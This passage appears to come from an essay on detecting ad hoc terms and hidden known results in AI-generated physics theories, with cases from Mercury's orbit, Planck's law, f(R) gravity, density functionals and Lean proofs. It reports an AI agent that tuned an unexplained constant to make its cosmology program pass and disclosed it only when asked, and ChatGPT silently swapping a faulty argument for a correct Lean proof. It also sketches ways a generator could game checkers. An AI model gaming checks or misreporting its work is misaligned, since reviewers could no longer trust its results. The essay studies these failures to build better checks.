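G_μν describes the curvature, T_μν describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ is a constant. The form of the equations follows from general requirements:

- All freely falling bodies follow the same paths, and the geometry of space and time determines those paths.
- This geometry is the only gravitational field (Brans–Dicke theory drops this requirement).
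- The equations take the same form in all coordinates and contain no derivatives of the geometry beyond the second.
- Matter conserves energy and momentum at every point.

In the early 1970s the mathematician David Lovelock proved that in four dimensions these requirements allow only one other term, the cosmological constant. Observations of the universe's expansion show that the constant is far too small to affect the planets.

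Newton's theory then fixes κ. For weak gravity and slow bodies, the field equations reduce to ∇²Φ = ½κc⁴ρ, where Φ is the gravitational potential and ρ is the density of matter. Newton's law is ∇²Φ = 4πGρ, so κ must equal 8πG/c⁴. The Newtonian limit is therefore only partly derived, because physicists chose κ to give the right strength of gravity, while the inverse-square form follows from the field equations.

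Nothing remains to adjust for Mercury. According to the theory, the long axis of a planet's orbit turns on each circuit by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. The orbits of other planets give GM, and Mercury's orbit has a = 57.9 million kilometres and e = 0.206. With these values, the extra angle is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives the observed 43 arcseconds.

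A rival theory could recover the same results with a separate constant for each. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016, which also turns Mercury's orbit by an extra 43 arcseconds per century. But the same exponent turns the Earth's orbit by an extra 10.4 arcseconds per century, and the correct value is 3.8. A generator could repair this by giving the Earth its own exponent, and could then match the bending of starlight by doubling the Newtonian estimate.

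| Result | Constant fixed in general relativity | Constant fixed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of gravity in Newton's regime | κ | G |
| Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century | none | exponent for Mercury |
| Earth's orbit, 3.8 arcseconds per century | none | exponent for the Earth |
| Starlight grazing the Sun, 1.75 arcseconds | none | factor of 2 for light |
| Total | 1 constant for 4 results | 4 constants for 4 results |

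Both theories pass all four checks. General relativity could still have failed three of them after Newton's theory had fixed κ, but the rival could not have failed any. The rival also gives no prediction for Venus until someone chooses a third exponent.

The count misses cases in which a theorist uses a known result to choose the form of a theory without adjusting any constant. Einstein had hoped to explain Mercury's orbit since 1907, and an earlier version of his theory gave only 18 arcseconds. He had the observed value in mind, but his final equations left him no way to tune the answer, so it is hard to say whether Mercury meets the standard of use-novelty.

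The trace also does not show the search behind a derivation. A theoretical physicist writing for Science 2.0 wants to know how many candidate theories the developers tried before publishing one that matches a known observation. If a generator tried 64 forms of the field equations and kept the one that gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds, the match would be poor evidence for the theory, even though the derivation contains no tuned constant.

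### What makes a hypothesis ad hoc

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with ad hoc hypotheses, which scientists add only to save a theory from contrary evidence. *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (Schindler, 2018) reviews the main accounts and proposes another.

Karl Popper thought the fault of an ad hoc hypothesis was that scientists can test it only against the evidence that prompted it. Imre Lakatos required more than testability. He called a change to a theory progressive if it predicts new facts and observation confirms some of them, and degenerating if it only accounts for known problems. Many later philosophers hold a similar view, that a hypothesis is ad hoc until it has support from evidence beyond what it was meant to explain.

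*How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (Forster and Sober, 1994) connects ad hocness to accurate prediction using the result behind the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a family of formulas will predict new data. The estimate equals the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting formula gives to the existing data, minus the number of adjustable constants. If general relativity and its four-constant rival fit equally well, general relativity scores three units higher. Sharing a constant improves prediction because more data determine its value, so an error in one measurement distorts it less.

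Schindler's own account concerns reasons instead of tests. A hypothesis is ad hoc if neither the theory it saves nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it. The reason might be a derivation or a causal mechanism, but the theory that supplies it must have empirical support. Otherwise a theorist could justify any hypothesis by inventing a theory that implies it.

The accounts disagree about the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in a medium, the aether, and that the Earth's motion through the aether should affect light's travel time. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no such effect. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately proposed that bodies moving through the aether shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), just enough to hide the effect. At the Earth's orbital speed,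 the contraction is about five parts in a billion.

Popper used the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction as his example of a hypothesis with no independent tests. But Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it predicted a new aether effect, one that depends on the apparatus's speed. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had looked for this effect and not found it. Popper conceded the point, though he still considered the contraction less testable than special relativity. On Lakatos's account, the contraction is ad hoc because its new prediction failed. Akaike's penalty doesn't apply to the contraction because the contraction formula has no adjustable constant.

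Schindler considers the contraction ad hoc because Lorentz had no good reason to expect it. Lorentz suggested that the forces holding matter together change with motion in the same way as electric forces, but admitted that "there is no reason" to assume this. In 1915 he wrote to Einstein that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this explanation more. Schindler takes the letter as evidence that physicists look for theoretical reasons when they judge whether a hypothesis is ad hoc. The philosopher Elie Zahar disagrees that the contraction was ad hoc, because he thinks Lorentz derived it from the behaviour of these forces.

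The accounts split differently on two other cases. In 1845 and 1846, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier postulated a new planet, Neptune, to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit. The Higgs mechanism explains how elementary particles get their masses, but physicists had to take many of those masses from measurement instead of deriving them from the theory.

| Hypothesis | Popper's testability | Independent support | Schindler's coherence |
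|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction, after its new prediction failed | Not ad hoc | Ad hoc | Ad hoc |
| Neptune, before anyone saw it | Not ad hoc | Ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
| Higgs mechanism, after the particle's discovery | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc | Ad hoc |

Schindler's objection to the independent-support account is especially relevant to AI-generated theories. He borrows an example from the philosopher E. C. Barnes, in which a creationist claims that God planted all fossils to test people's faith. Every new fossil fits this claim, but the claim is still ad hoc. A regime patch gains support just as easily. Because it copies the known result, every new measurement in the regime agrees with it.

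The trace uses all these accounts. Marking entries that serve one limit follows Popper and Lakatos, and counting constants follows Forster and Sober. Schindler's account adds a check on whether anything else in the theory, or in established physics, gives a reason to expect each marked entry. *The magic of ad hoc solutions* (2022) suggests also checking whether the entry identifies what was wrong. The constant α used by Nguyen's agent would have failed both checks, because it reduced the error but had no source in the theory and didn't identify the fault.

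Schindler counts Planck's energy steps as ad hoc because physicists at first had no theoretical reason for them. A checker who rejected theories by this standard would therefore have rejected Planck's in 1900, though Schindler accepts that using an ad hoc hypothesis is reasonable when nothing better is available. The trace is more lenient in this case because it does not mark the energy steps.

Checkers cannot yet automate this judgment either. In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, Votsis proposes a way to measure how ad hoc a hypothesis is, with machine scientists in mind, but says it is impractical in its current form.

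### Where an inserted limit hides

The simplest way to hide a known limit in a theory is to restate it as an axiom in other words. A theory of radiation might assume that "long waves share energy as ordinary matter does". This sounds general, but it gives each long wave an energy of kT, and multiplying by the number of waves at each frequency produces the Rayleigh–Jeans law. If nothing else in the theory uses the axiom, the trace marks it.

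A definition can also guarantee a limit. Suppose a theory's force F between masses M and m doesn't follow the inverse-square law. The generator can define an "effective distance" r_eff = √(GMm/F), which makes F = GMm/r_eff² true for any positive F. The theory then appears to recover Newton's law, but the match follows from the definition alone. A reviewer should therefore require that distance be defined independently of F, and that the inverse-square law in that distance be derived from the theory's own assumptions in the Newtonian limit.

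r_eff = √(GMm/F)

and then F = GMm/r_eff² holds exactly, whatever F is. The checker should ask how to measure r_eff without first measuring the force. If nobody can, the recovered law is only the definition rearranged.

Regularization leaves more room for a hidden choice. Some calculations produce an infinite sum, which physicists make finite by damping its later terms. They then discard the part that grows without bound as the damping weakens. For the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + …, multiplying the nth term by e^(−εn) gives

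1/ε² − 1/12 + (terms that vanish as ε goes to zero)

and leaves −1/12. Multiplying by e^(−ε(n + a)) looks like an equally harmless choice, but gives

1/ε² − a/ε + a²/2 − 1/12 + (terms that vanish)

which leaves a²/2 − 1/12. By choosing a, the generator can obtain any value from −1/12 upwards, including whichever one the limit requires. The checker should ask for a physical reason for the damping and repeat the calculation with other forms of it. If the answer changes and physics doesn't single out one form, the choice counts as an adjustable constant.

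An approximation can be accurate where the checker tests a limit and fail elsewhere. For example, a generator could simplify Einstein's equations by keeping the terms proportional to the strength of gravity and dropping those proportional to its square. The simplified theory recovers Newton's law and predicts the correct 1.75 arcseconds for the Sun's bending of starlight. In the notation for solar-system tests, however, it has γ = 1 but β = 0, so it predicts that Mercury's orbit turns by 57 arcseconds per century instead of 43. To catch such errors, the checker should estimate the size of the dropped terms under the conditions where the theory makes its new claims.

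The known answer can also enter partway through the algebra, where no list of assumptions includes it. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) grades language models' calculations with a prompt that classes a derivation as unfaithful if the model changes a sign or factor without justification to match a known result, replaces its own computed value with one from the literature, or makes two errors that cancel. A checker can apply the same criteria to each step, but a long derivation has many steps where a generator could make such a change.

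### What a proof assistant can settle

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof, so an unjustified sign change makes the proof fail. Lean can also do part of the assumption trace. The checker can delete a hypothesis and see whether the proof still compiles, which shows whether that proof needs the hypothesis. Even if it does, a different proof of the same result might not.

*Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) applies this approach to the Seiberg–Witten solution, a result in quantum field theory. It separates mathematical axioms, which are established results that nobody has yet proved in Lean, from physical postulates, which state the physical assumptions in Lean. Together they form the "trusted base", everything a reader must believe to believe the result. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

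But the list omits assumptions that appear as hypotheses in the theorem's statement. *Thermodynamic Limits of Proof* (2026) reports a scan of 121 Lean theorems and lemmas that found only standard logical axioms, because physical premises such as special relativity entered as hypotheses. A generator could exploit this by proving the theorem "If this theory reduces to Newton's at low speed, then it reduces to Newton's at low speed." Lean would accept it, and the command would list no physical axiom. The checker therefore has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on.

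Less obvious versions occur without any intent to deceive. *FormalScience* (2026) examines physics arguments that AI agents translated into Lean with human help. One translation assumed the physics as a hypothesis, and Lean verified only that two equal functions have equal derivatives. Other translations were more useful because they stated premises that the original arguments had left implicit. A checker could add those premises to the list in the first step of the trace.

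Lean can therefore check whether a limit follows from the stated assumptions, but not whether the generator chose those assumptions to produce it. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) similarly concludes that, even with formalization, scientific judgment and empirical evidence are still needed to decide whether definitions express the intended physics and whether approximations are appropriate.

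### The Navier–Stokes formalization

A dispute in mathematics shows that a valid Lean proof may not verify the argument that accompanies it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous open question was whether they ever allow a smooth flow to become infinitely fast. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI model had proved that they do, and released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof.

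Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that they don't correspond. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest Lean theorems need five. The paper also bounds the effect of pressure using one quantity, while the Lean version uses two and reaches its bound by a different argument.

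They also show how this can happen in a simple case, in which they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to translate the argument into Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof because the theorem was true, but the written argument was wrong. A system that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its output has an incentive to replace a faulty argument instead of reporting the fault.

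Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

An assumption trace would also be unreliable if the paper's derivation differed from the one Lean checked. A generator could submit a paper that derives Newton's law from general principles, along with a Lean proof that takes part of the law as a hypothesis. A checker who traced the assumptions in the paper and relied on Lean for the logic would credit the theory with deriving Newton's law, even though nobody had verified that derivation. To prevent this, the checker has to trace the assumptions of the same derivation that Lean checked.

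The result also depends on a condition that many mathematicians find contrived. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof adds an external force designed to make the flow infinitely fast. The official problem statement allows this, and the mathematician Diego Córdoba defends including a force because all known fluids are under some external force. But three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a very contrived force, unlike any in nature. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the official problem settled but the main one still open. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this disagreement, because a force designed to produce the result is as valid a hypothesis as gravity.

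## When an added term is legitimate: cases from gravity and chemistry

Adding a term to a theory so that it meets a known limit can be legitimate. A checker that rejected every theory with such a term would not have to trace assumptions, but it would have rejected Planck's radiation law when Planck first presented it. It would also reject a widely studied model of gravity and many of the formulas that chemists use every day.

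### Planck's formula of October 1900

Planck worked with the energy U and entropy S of an oscillator that exchanges light with its hot surroundings. Thermodynamics gives 1/T = dS/dU, so the second derivative, d²S/dU², describes how 1/T changes as the oscillator gains energy. For light of one frequency, the two ends of the spectrum require different expressions:

- Wien's law: d²S/dU² = −α/(βU)
- energy proportional to temperature, U = αT: d²S/dU² = −α/U²

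Planck added the two denominators:

d²S/dU² = −α/(βU + U²)

When U is small, βU dominates and the expression gives Wien's law. When U is large, U² dominates. Integrating once gives 1/T = (α/β) ln(1 + β/U), and solving for U gives

U = β/(e^(β/αT) − 1)

This is Planck's law, with α = k and β = hν in modern notation.

Planck had no reason to add the U² term before October. According to *The Ultraviolet myth* (2024), he had claimed to derive Wien's law from a relation between entropy and energy. On 7 October, the physicist Heinrich Rubens visited him with new measurements at long wavelengths, where Wien's law clearly failed. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) takes its account of the visit from Georg Hettner, one of Rubens's students.

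*The invention of the quantum energy concept according to Planck* gives the range of the measurements as wavelengths of 30 to 60 micrometres and temperatures of 200 to 1,500 °C, so the control parameter x = hν/kT ran from about 0.14 to about 1.0. Wien's law gives 13% of the correct intensity at the low end of this range and 64% at the high end, while the Rayleigh–Jeans law is 7% too high at the low end and 73% too high at the high end. The measurements therefore revealed the missing limit and covered part of the gap between the two laws.

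The added term brought no new constant. Wien's law already had two, and measurements at high frequencies fix both, so Planck's formula predicts the intensity at long wavelengths. Other ways of joining the two expressions get that intensity wrong. For example, replacing βU + U² with U√(β² + U²) gives the same expressions at the extremes, but with constants taken from high-frequency measurements, it predicts only half the correct intensity at long wavelengths.

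Planck presented the formula on 19 October as the simplest one after Wien's, and the experimenters quickly confirmed it. He knew that his entropy expression had no theoretical foundation. On 14 December he offered one, which *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) describes as a count of the ways to share a fixed energy among many oscillators. If the energy comes in P equal elements of size ε and there are N oscillators, the number of ways is

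W = (N + P − 1)! / ((N − 1)! P!)

Boltzmann's relation S = k ln W then gives an entropy per oscillator whose second derivative is −k/(εU + U²). This matches the October expression if β is the size of the energy element.

The December derivation was weak as new evidence for the spectrum, because Planck already knew which entropy he had to reach. Its main contribution was to connect the constants to other physics. One of them, k, also appears in the theory of gases, so Planck could calculate the electron's charge from radiation measurements. His value was about 2% below the modern one. A ban on added terms would have excluded a correct law for the eight weeks between the two meetings.

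### Screening in the Hu–Sawicki model

The expansion of the universe is accelerating. The standard explanation adds a cosmological constant to general relativity. Hu and Sawicki (2007), in *Models of f(R) Cosmic Acceleration that Evade Solar-System Tests*, instead add a function f(R) of the curvature R to the quantity from which physicists derive Einstein's equations:

f(R) = −m² · c₁(R/m²)ⁿ / (c₂(R/m²)ⁿ + 1)

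The average density of matter today fixes m². The other parameters are adjustable:

- **c₁/c₂** sets the constant value that f approaches at high curvature. This constant drives the acceleration, and matching the observed expansion requires c₁/c₂ to be about 19.
- **c₁/c₂²** sets the size of the remaining departure from general relativity. Physicists usually quote it as |f_R0|, today's average strength of a new field, f_R = df/dR.
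- **n** sets how quickly the field weakens as curvature rises.

The new field carries an extra force up to a third as strong as ordinary gravity. If it acted at full strength near the Sun, the light-bending parameter γ would be 1/2, which the Cassini measurement rules out. The model escapes this result by screening, which suppresses the extra force where matter is dense:

1. High density produces high curvature, as in general relativity.
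2. At high curvature, |f_R| is proportional to 1/Rⁿ⁺¹, so the field is nearly zero inside a dense body. Its range also becomes very short.
3. Deep inside the body the field hardly changes from place to place. The extra force comes from changes in the field, so it nearly vanishes there.
4. The field rises to its outside value across a thin shell near the surface. Only the matter in that shell produces an extra force outside the body.
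5. If the body's gravitational potential is less than about 1.5 times the strength of the surrounding field, no thin shell forms and the extra force acts at full strength.

The curvature in the Sun's part of the galaxy is about 30,000 times the cosmic average. If n = 1 and |f_R0| = 10⁻⁶, for example, the field there is about 900 million times weaker than |f_R0|, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing by the potential at the Sun's surface, 2 × 10⁻⁶, gives a departure of γ from 1 of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is some 40,000 times too small for Cassini to detect. This calculation assumes that the galaxy itself is screened, which Hu and Sawicki estimate requires |f_R0| below about 10⁻⁶.

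In the model's defence, the same field equation produces the force in empty regions and suppresses it near the Sun, without a separate rule to switch it off there. The equation also predicts effects in intermediate conditions, such as matter clustering more strongly on scales shorter than the field's range. *Implications of f(R) gravity on late-time cosmic structure growth* (2025) adds that the cosmological constant follows from the modified law of gravity, and so is not "an ad hoc fluid".

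The main criticism is that Hu and Sawicki chose the function for its limits. They list the properties they wanted before giving the formula. They describe the model as having no true cosmological constant, because f goes to zero at zero curvature. But the average curvature of the universe has only fallen to about 41m² so far, and they note that the function's shape well below that value doesn't affect the model's predictions. With n = 1 and |f_R0| = 10⁻⁶, f is today within about two parts in a million of its constant value. *The Standard siren tests of viable f(R) cosmologies* (2026) rewrites the n = 1 function as −2Λ/(1 + bΛ/R), where Λ is the cosmological constant and b measures the departure from it. So Hu and Sawicki put the acceleration in through their choice of limit, although the screening has a mechanism.

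### What observers found

Measurements of the expansion alone barely test the model, as Hu and Sawicki expected, but clustering tests it better. *Testing Scale-Dependent Modified Gravity with DESI DR1* (Gonzalez, Niz and colleagues, 2026) looked for the extra clustering in a large galaxy survey and found none. For n = 1 it reports |f_R0| < 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, which limits the range of the force to about 18 megaparsecs (59 million light years).

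Desmond and Ferreira (2020), in *Galaxy morphology rules out astrophysically relevant Hu-Sawicki f(R) gravity*, tested a more specific prediction. In a small, isolated galaxy, the stars are dense enough to be screened from the extra force, but the gas is not. The force would therefore pull the gas away from the stars and bend the disc of stars into a U shape. Desmond and Ferreira compared gas and star positions in 15,634 galaxies and measured the shapes of 4,149 discs. They traced an apparent signal from earlier work to fewer than ten extreme galaxies.

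Without those galaxies, they found no extra force, and for n = 1 they report |f_R0| < 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. At that value practically every astronomical object is screened, so they conclude that the model "can have no relevance to astrophysics or cosmology". Their bound is about 1,900 times tighter than the clustering bound, but it is a one-standard-deviation limit and depends on how they modelled each galaxy's surroundings.

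Cosmologists still use the model to measure how sensitive their tests are. *Euclid preparation. Review of forecast constraints on dark energy and modified gravity* (2025) includes it in forecasts for the Euclid space telescope. Del Popolo (2026), in *Shear, vorticity, and f(R) theories*, calculates how far matter around a galaxy cluster expands before it starts to fall back. At |f_R0| = 10⁻⁵ this distance differs from general relativity's prediction by about 3%, but the measurement error is about 20%. At 10⁻⁶ there is practically no difference. No observation can rule the model out completely, because it approaches general relativity with a cosmological constant as |f_R0| goes to zero.

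### Density functionals fitted to energies

In density functional theory, a program adjusts the electron density until the functional gives the lowest energy. The exact functional would give the right energy and density. An approximate functional can give an accurate energy with an inaccurate density because its errors cancel, and fitting many constants to energies makes this more likely.

Michael Medvedev and four colleagues tested for this in a 2017 paper in *Science*. Two of them, Jianwei Sun and John Perdew, had helped design the constraint-based functional SCAN. The team used 128 functionals to calculate the densities of 14 atoms and ions, then compared the densities and their first and second derivatives with near-exact values. The calculated densities had become more accurate until the early 2000s, when functionals with many fitted constants and few exact constraints reversed the trend.

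Kepp (2017) argues in *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path* that this conclusion is too general. Nine functionals account for the reversal, almost all published by one research group in 2011 and 2012, and other recent functionals did well. Thirteen of the 14 test systems have only two or four electrons, and ten have charges between +3 and +8. Electrons in such ions are packed much more tightly than in ordinary molecules. Kepp also objects that the team compared density errors in these ions with energy errors in quite different molecules.

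He therefore calculated the energy needed to remove two electrons from each of six ions and compared it with measurements. For the most compact ion, he scored each functional by multiplying its energy error by its density error, so a lower score is better. M06-2X, a heavily fitted functional that Medvedev and colleagues had ranked low, scored 0.5. PBE0, which has no fitted constants, scored 2.0, and M06, a fitted relative of M06-2X, scored 5.3.

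These scores show that fitted functionals can differ greatly. But multiplying the errors is a poor way to detect the problem Medvedev and colleagues described, because a functional with no energy error and a badly wrong density would score zero, the best possible result.

*Science* published a comment by Kepp and a response from Medvedev and colleagues, and *How good are recent density functionals for ground and excited states* (2022) cites both. After the comment, Kepp argued in *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017) that a functional can temporarily get worse in one respect while still approaching the exact functional.

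The dispute partly reflects different aims. *The quest for a universal density functional* (2012) calls the exact functional "essentially unknowable" and notes that the best functional for one application is often not the best for another. A chemist who needs reaction energies can reasonably use a fitted functional within the range where others have tested it, but the fit doesn't justify claiming that the functional is close to the exact one.

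Machine-learned functionals raise the same question, but they have far more adjustable constants. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) introduces Skala, a neural-network functional. Skala's developers suggest that the network could learn some exact constraints from enough data, since building them in would limit what it can represent. A constraint that nobody built in or trained on can serve as a withheld check.

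By 2026 Skala had performed well on molecular energies, but its accuracy elsewhere was less certain. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) notes that the reported training data for Skala-1.1 contained molecules and atoms but no periodic densities, the kind found in crystals, so it tests whether the accuracy carries over to solids. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) tests Skala on molecules excited by light and cautions against assuming that learned functionals work outside their training domain.

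### Criteria for an added term

The table compares these cases with α, the constant that an AI agent tuned to make its cosmology program pass.

| Added part | Other work it does | Prediction outside the conditions it was added for | Declared by its author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck's U² term | After December, connects radiation to the theory of gases | Intensity throughout the transition; confirmed | Yes |
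| Hu and Sawicki's function | Produces both the acceleration and the screened force | Extra clustering, and gas displaced from stars; not found | Yes |
| Constants in heavily fitted functionals | Improve energies for many kinds of molecule | Electron densities; poor for compact ions in nine functionals | Yes, as fitted constants |
| α in the cosmology program | None | Clustering in other cosmologies; probably wrong, but not measured | Only when asked |

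A new term may at first explain nothing beyond the limit it was added to match. Planck's U² term had no deeper justification in October 1900, so a checker should have treated the formula as provisional and asked for measurements between the two known limits. The checker should also specify which further results would count in a term's favor. Accurate molecular energies support using a functional to calculate molecular energies, but they are weak evidence that its electron densities are accurate.

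A theory needs a prediction between the regimes that could fail. Just making a prediction there isn't enough, because even the conditional radiation law does that. Planck's formula had no spare constant that could be adjusted to correct a wrong intensity. Hu and Sawicki's model, however, can be kept after each failed search by making |f_R0| smaller, and it still accelerates the expansion because the inserted constant remains. Before testing such a theory, the checker should ask for the smallest value of the adjustable constant at which the theory still differs measurably from the established one.

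These criteria would not have distinguished Planck's formula from Hu and Sawicki's model when each was published. Planck, like Hu and Sawicki, declared the choices he had made, and both proposals made testable predictions. Only later measurements separated them. A term can therefore be legitimate to propose before there is evidence for it.

Declaring a term doesn't make it correct, but it lets the checker discount the successes the term was added to produce. Hu and Sawicki's model earns no credit for matching the observed acceleration or passing Solar System tests, since they designed it to do both. It would have earned credit for predicting extra clustering if observers had found it. If a generator is rewarded for acceptance, a ban on added terms gives it an incentive to hide them. The checker can reduce that incentive by accepting declared terms, giving no credit for the limits they were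 added to meet, and rejecting theories with undeclared terms.

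## Two AI-assisted physics results of 2026 and their limit checks

Two AI-assisted physics results from 2026 show what limit checks can establish in practice. Nobody has shown that either is gamed. The first is a formula within an established theory, so physicists could compare it with a calculation that has only one right answer. The second is a proposed quantum theory of gravity, for which no such calculation exists.

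### A formula for gluon amplitudes

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. A scattering amplitude is a number that physicists use to calculate how likely one set of particles is to collide and produce another. For gluons, it depends on their momenta and helicities. A gluon's helicity is plus if its spin points along its direction of motion and minus if it points the opposite way. Physicists normally find amplitudes by adding up Feynman diagrams, and the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons.

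Physicists often presume that a gluon amplitude is zero at tree level (in diagrams without closed loops) if exactly one gluon has minus helicity. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. The usual argument depends on a convenient choice of reference direction, which produces infinities when the gluons are "half-collinear". This arrangement needs complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so it can't occur in a real collision. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains why the amplitudes vanish otherwise and cites the exception. A checker who had listed "single-minus amplitudes are zero" as an established result, without stating when it holds, would have rejected a correct formula.

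In the half-collinear arrangement, an arrow in a plane represents each gluon, and the arrows add up to zero. If one gluon comes in and the rest go out, the amplitude for n gluons, apart from standard factors, is

A = the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of ½[s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)]

Here s(i, j) is +1 or −1, depending on the direction of the shorter turn from arrow i to arrow j, and 2…m stands for the sum of arrows 2 to m. Each factor is 1, 0 or −1, so A is too.

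The physicists had worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons themselves, and the six-gluon amplitude has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro then proposed the short formula. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week breaking down the proof, checking it by hand and writing it up. 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), a blog post by an amplitudes specialist, criticizes the paper for making it hard to judge how impressive the AI's contribution was.

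### Checks that determine a result and checks that only constrain it

The most important check was a recursion relation, which builds the amplitude for many gluons from quantities for smaller groups. It starts with known values for single gluons and pairs, then sums over the ways of splitting the ordered list of gluons into consecutive groups. This is equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams, so it gives exactly one value for any number of gluons with any allowed momenta, and a formula that differs from it anywhere is wrong.

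The proof shows that the formula agrees with the recursion for any number of gluons. Comparing them only for three to six gluons would not have ruled out a failure at seven. With one incoming gluon, every group of two or more outgoing gluons contributes zero, so only the split into single gluons remains. That term can be rearranged into the formula.

Guevara and colleagues also checked five properties that these amplitudes must have. One is a limit check, Weinberg's soft theorem. As the energy of the last gluon goes to zero,

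A(n gluons) → ½[s(n−1, n) + s(n, 1)] × A(n−1 gluons)

The other four properties relate amplitudes for the same momenta with the gluons listed in different orders. For example, moving the last gluon to the front of the list must leave the amplitude unchanged.

These five properties only constrain the amplitude, and a wrong formula can have all of them. One such formula doubles the correct amplitude whenever a quantity Q is greater than 3.1. Q is the sum of the areas of the parallelograms spanned by each pair of arrows, divided by the largest of those areas.

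- Q doesn't depend on the order of the gluons. The doubling therefore affects every term in the four order relations equally, and they still hold.
- When a gluon's energy goes to zero, its arrow shrinks to nothing and Q approaches its value for the remaining gluons. Either both sides of the soft theorem double or neither does, except where Q for the remaining gluons is exactly 3.1.
- Three arrows that add up to zero span equal areas, so Q is 3 and the formula is still correct for three gluons.

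The formula first goes wrong with four gluons. Taken in pairs, the arrows (−3, −4), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3) span areas of 4, 1, 5, 1, 3 and 2, so Q is 16/5, or 3.2. The wrong formula gives an amplitude of 2 instead of the correct 1, an error the recursion would expose immediately.

With a determining check, it also doesn't matter how the formula was found. Even if GPT-5.2 Pro had tried a thousand formulas before proposing this one, the proof would be just as good. The number of attempts would matter if the formula had passed only the five constraining checks.

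A check could settle whether the formula was correct because the formula follows from an existing theory of gluons. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the work to gravitons, the quanta of gravity, and its results can be checked against existing theory in the same way. In one region, its 44-term expression for five particles simplifies to a product of three factors. For a new theory of quantum gravity, there is no established theory to check against at high energies, so limit checks can rule out some candidates but can't show that one is correct.

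### Quantum gravity from the null cone

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, November 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity for empty space. Chandrasekaran is a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra helped with some of the calculations and proofs over several months, processing about 400 million tokens. In an October talk about his research with AI, Chandrasekaran said that the scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions, while AI agents develop calculations and review arguments.

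The theory describes a causal diamond, the region that light from one event can reach and from which light can still reach a later event. Two cones of light rays bound the region and meet at a surface called the corner. The construction has five main steps:

1. Start from the action of general relativity, the quantity from which Einstein's equations follow.
2. Solve the equations that restrict the data on the cones, using classical physics. This leaves the data that can vary freely, including gravitational waves and the area of the corner.
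3. Replace the classical relations between these quantities with quantum ones.
4. Choose a bell-shaped (Gaussian) reference state and build the other states from it.
5. Join neighbouring regions by summing over all the states on their shared boundary.

Chandrasekaran reports that the theory recovers three established results: Einstein's equations, the Bekenstein–Hawking entropy of black holes, and a small correction to that entropy.

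### What the three recovered limits test

Recovering Einstein's equations can't count as a prediction, because the first step assumes the action that produces them. The recovery still tests the other four steps, since quantizing a theory can destroy its classical limit. Chandrasekaran notes that loop quantum gravity, an older approach, still has an open problem of this kind. He reports recovering the equations and their first quantum corrections for states that start close to a classical spacetime.

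An assumption trace would not flag the action, because every result in the paper depends on it. The trace is therefore a weak test when one assumption contains the whole older theory.

The Bekenstein–Hawking formula gives a black hole an entropy of A/(4Għ), where A is the area of its horizon, G is Newton's constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. (Boltzmann's constant and the speed of light are set to 1.) Chandrasekaran derives it from a sum over the states inside the region. To set up such sums, he uses the fact that in general relativity the quantity A/(8πG) generates boosts at the corner, which are changes in the relative velocity of observers on its two sides. Extending a boost to imaginary values turns it into a rotation. A full rotation then contributes

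2π × A/(8πGħ) = A/(4Għ)

and each state of area A enters the sum with a weight of e^(−A/(4Għ)). So the factor of a quarter is present before anyone counts states. It comes from the 8π in Einstein's equations and the 2π in a full turn. If the quarter in the final entropy has the same origin, recovering it shows that the construction has kept the geometry of general relativity. It would be stronger evidence if a count of independent states gave the quarter without this weight.

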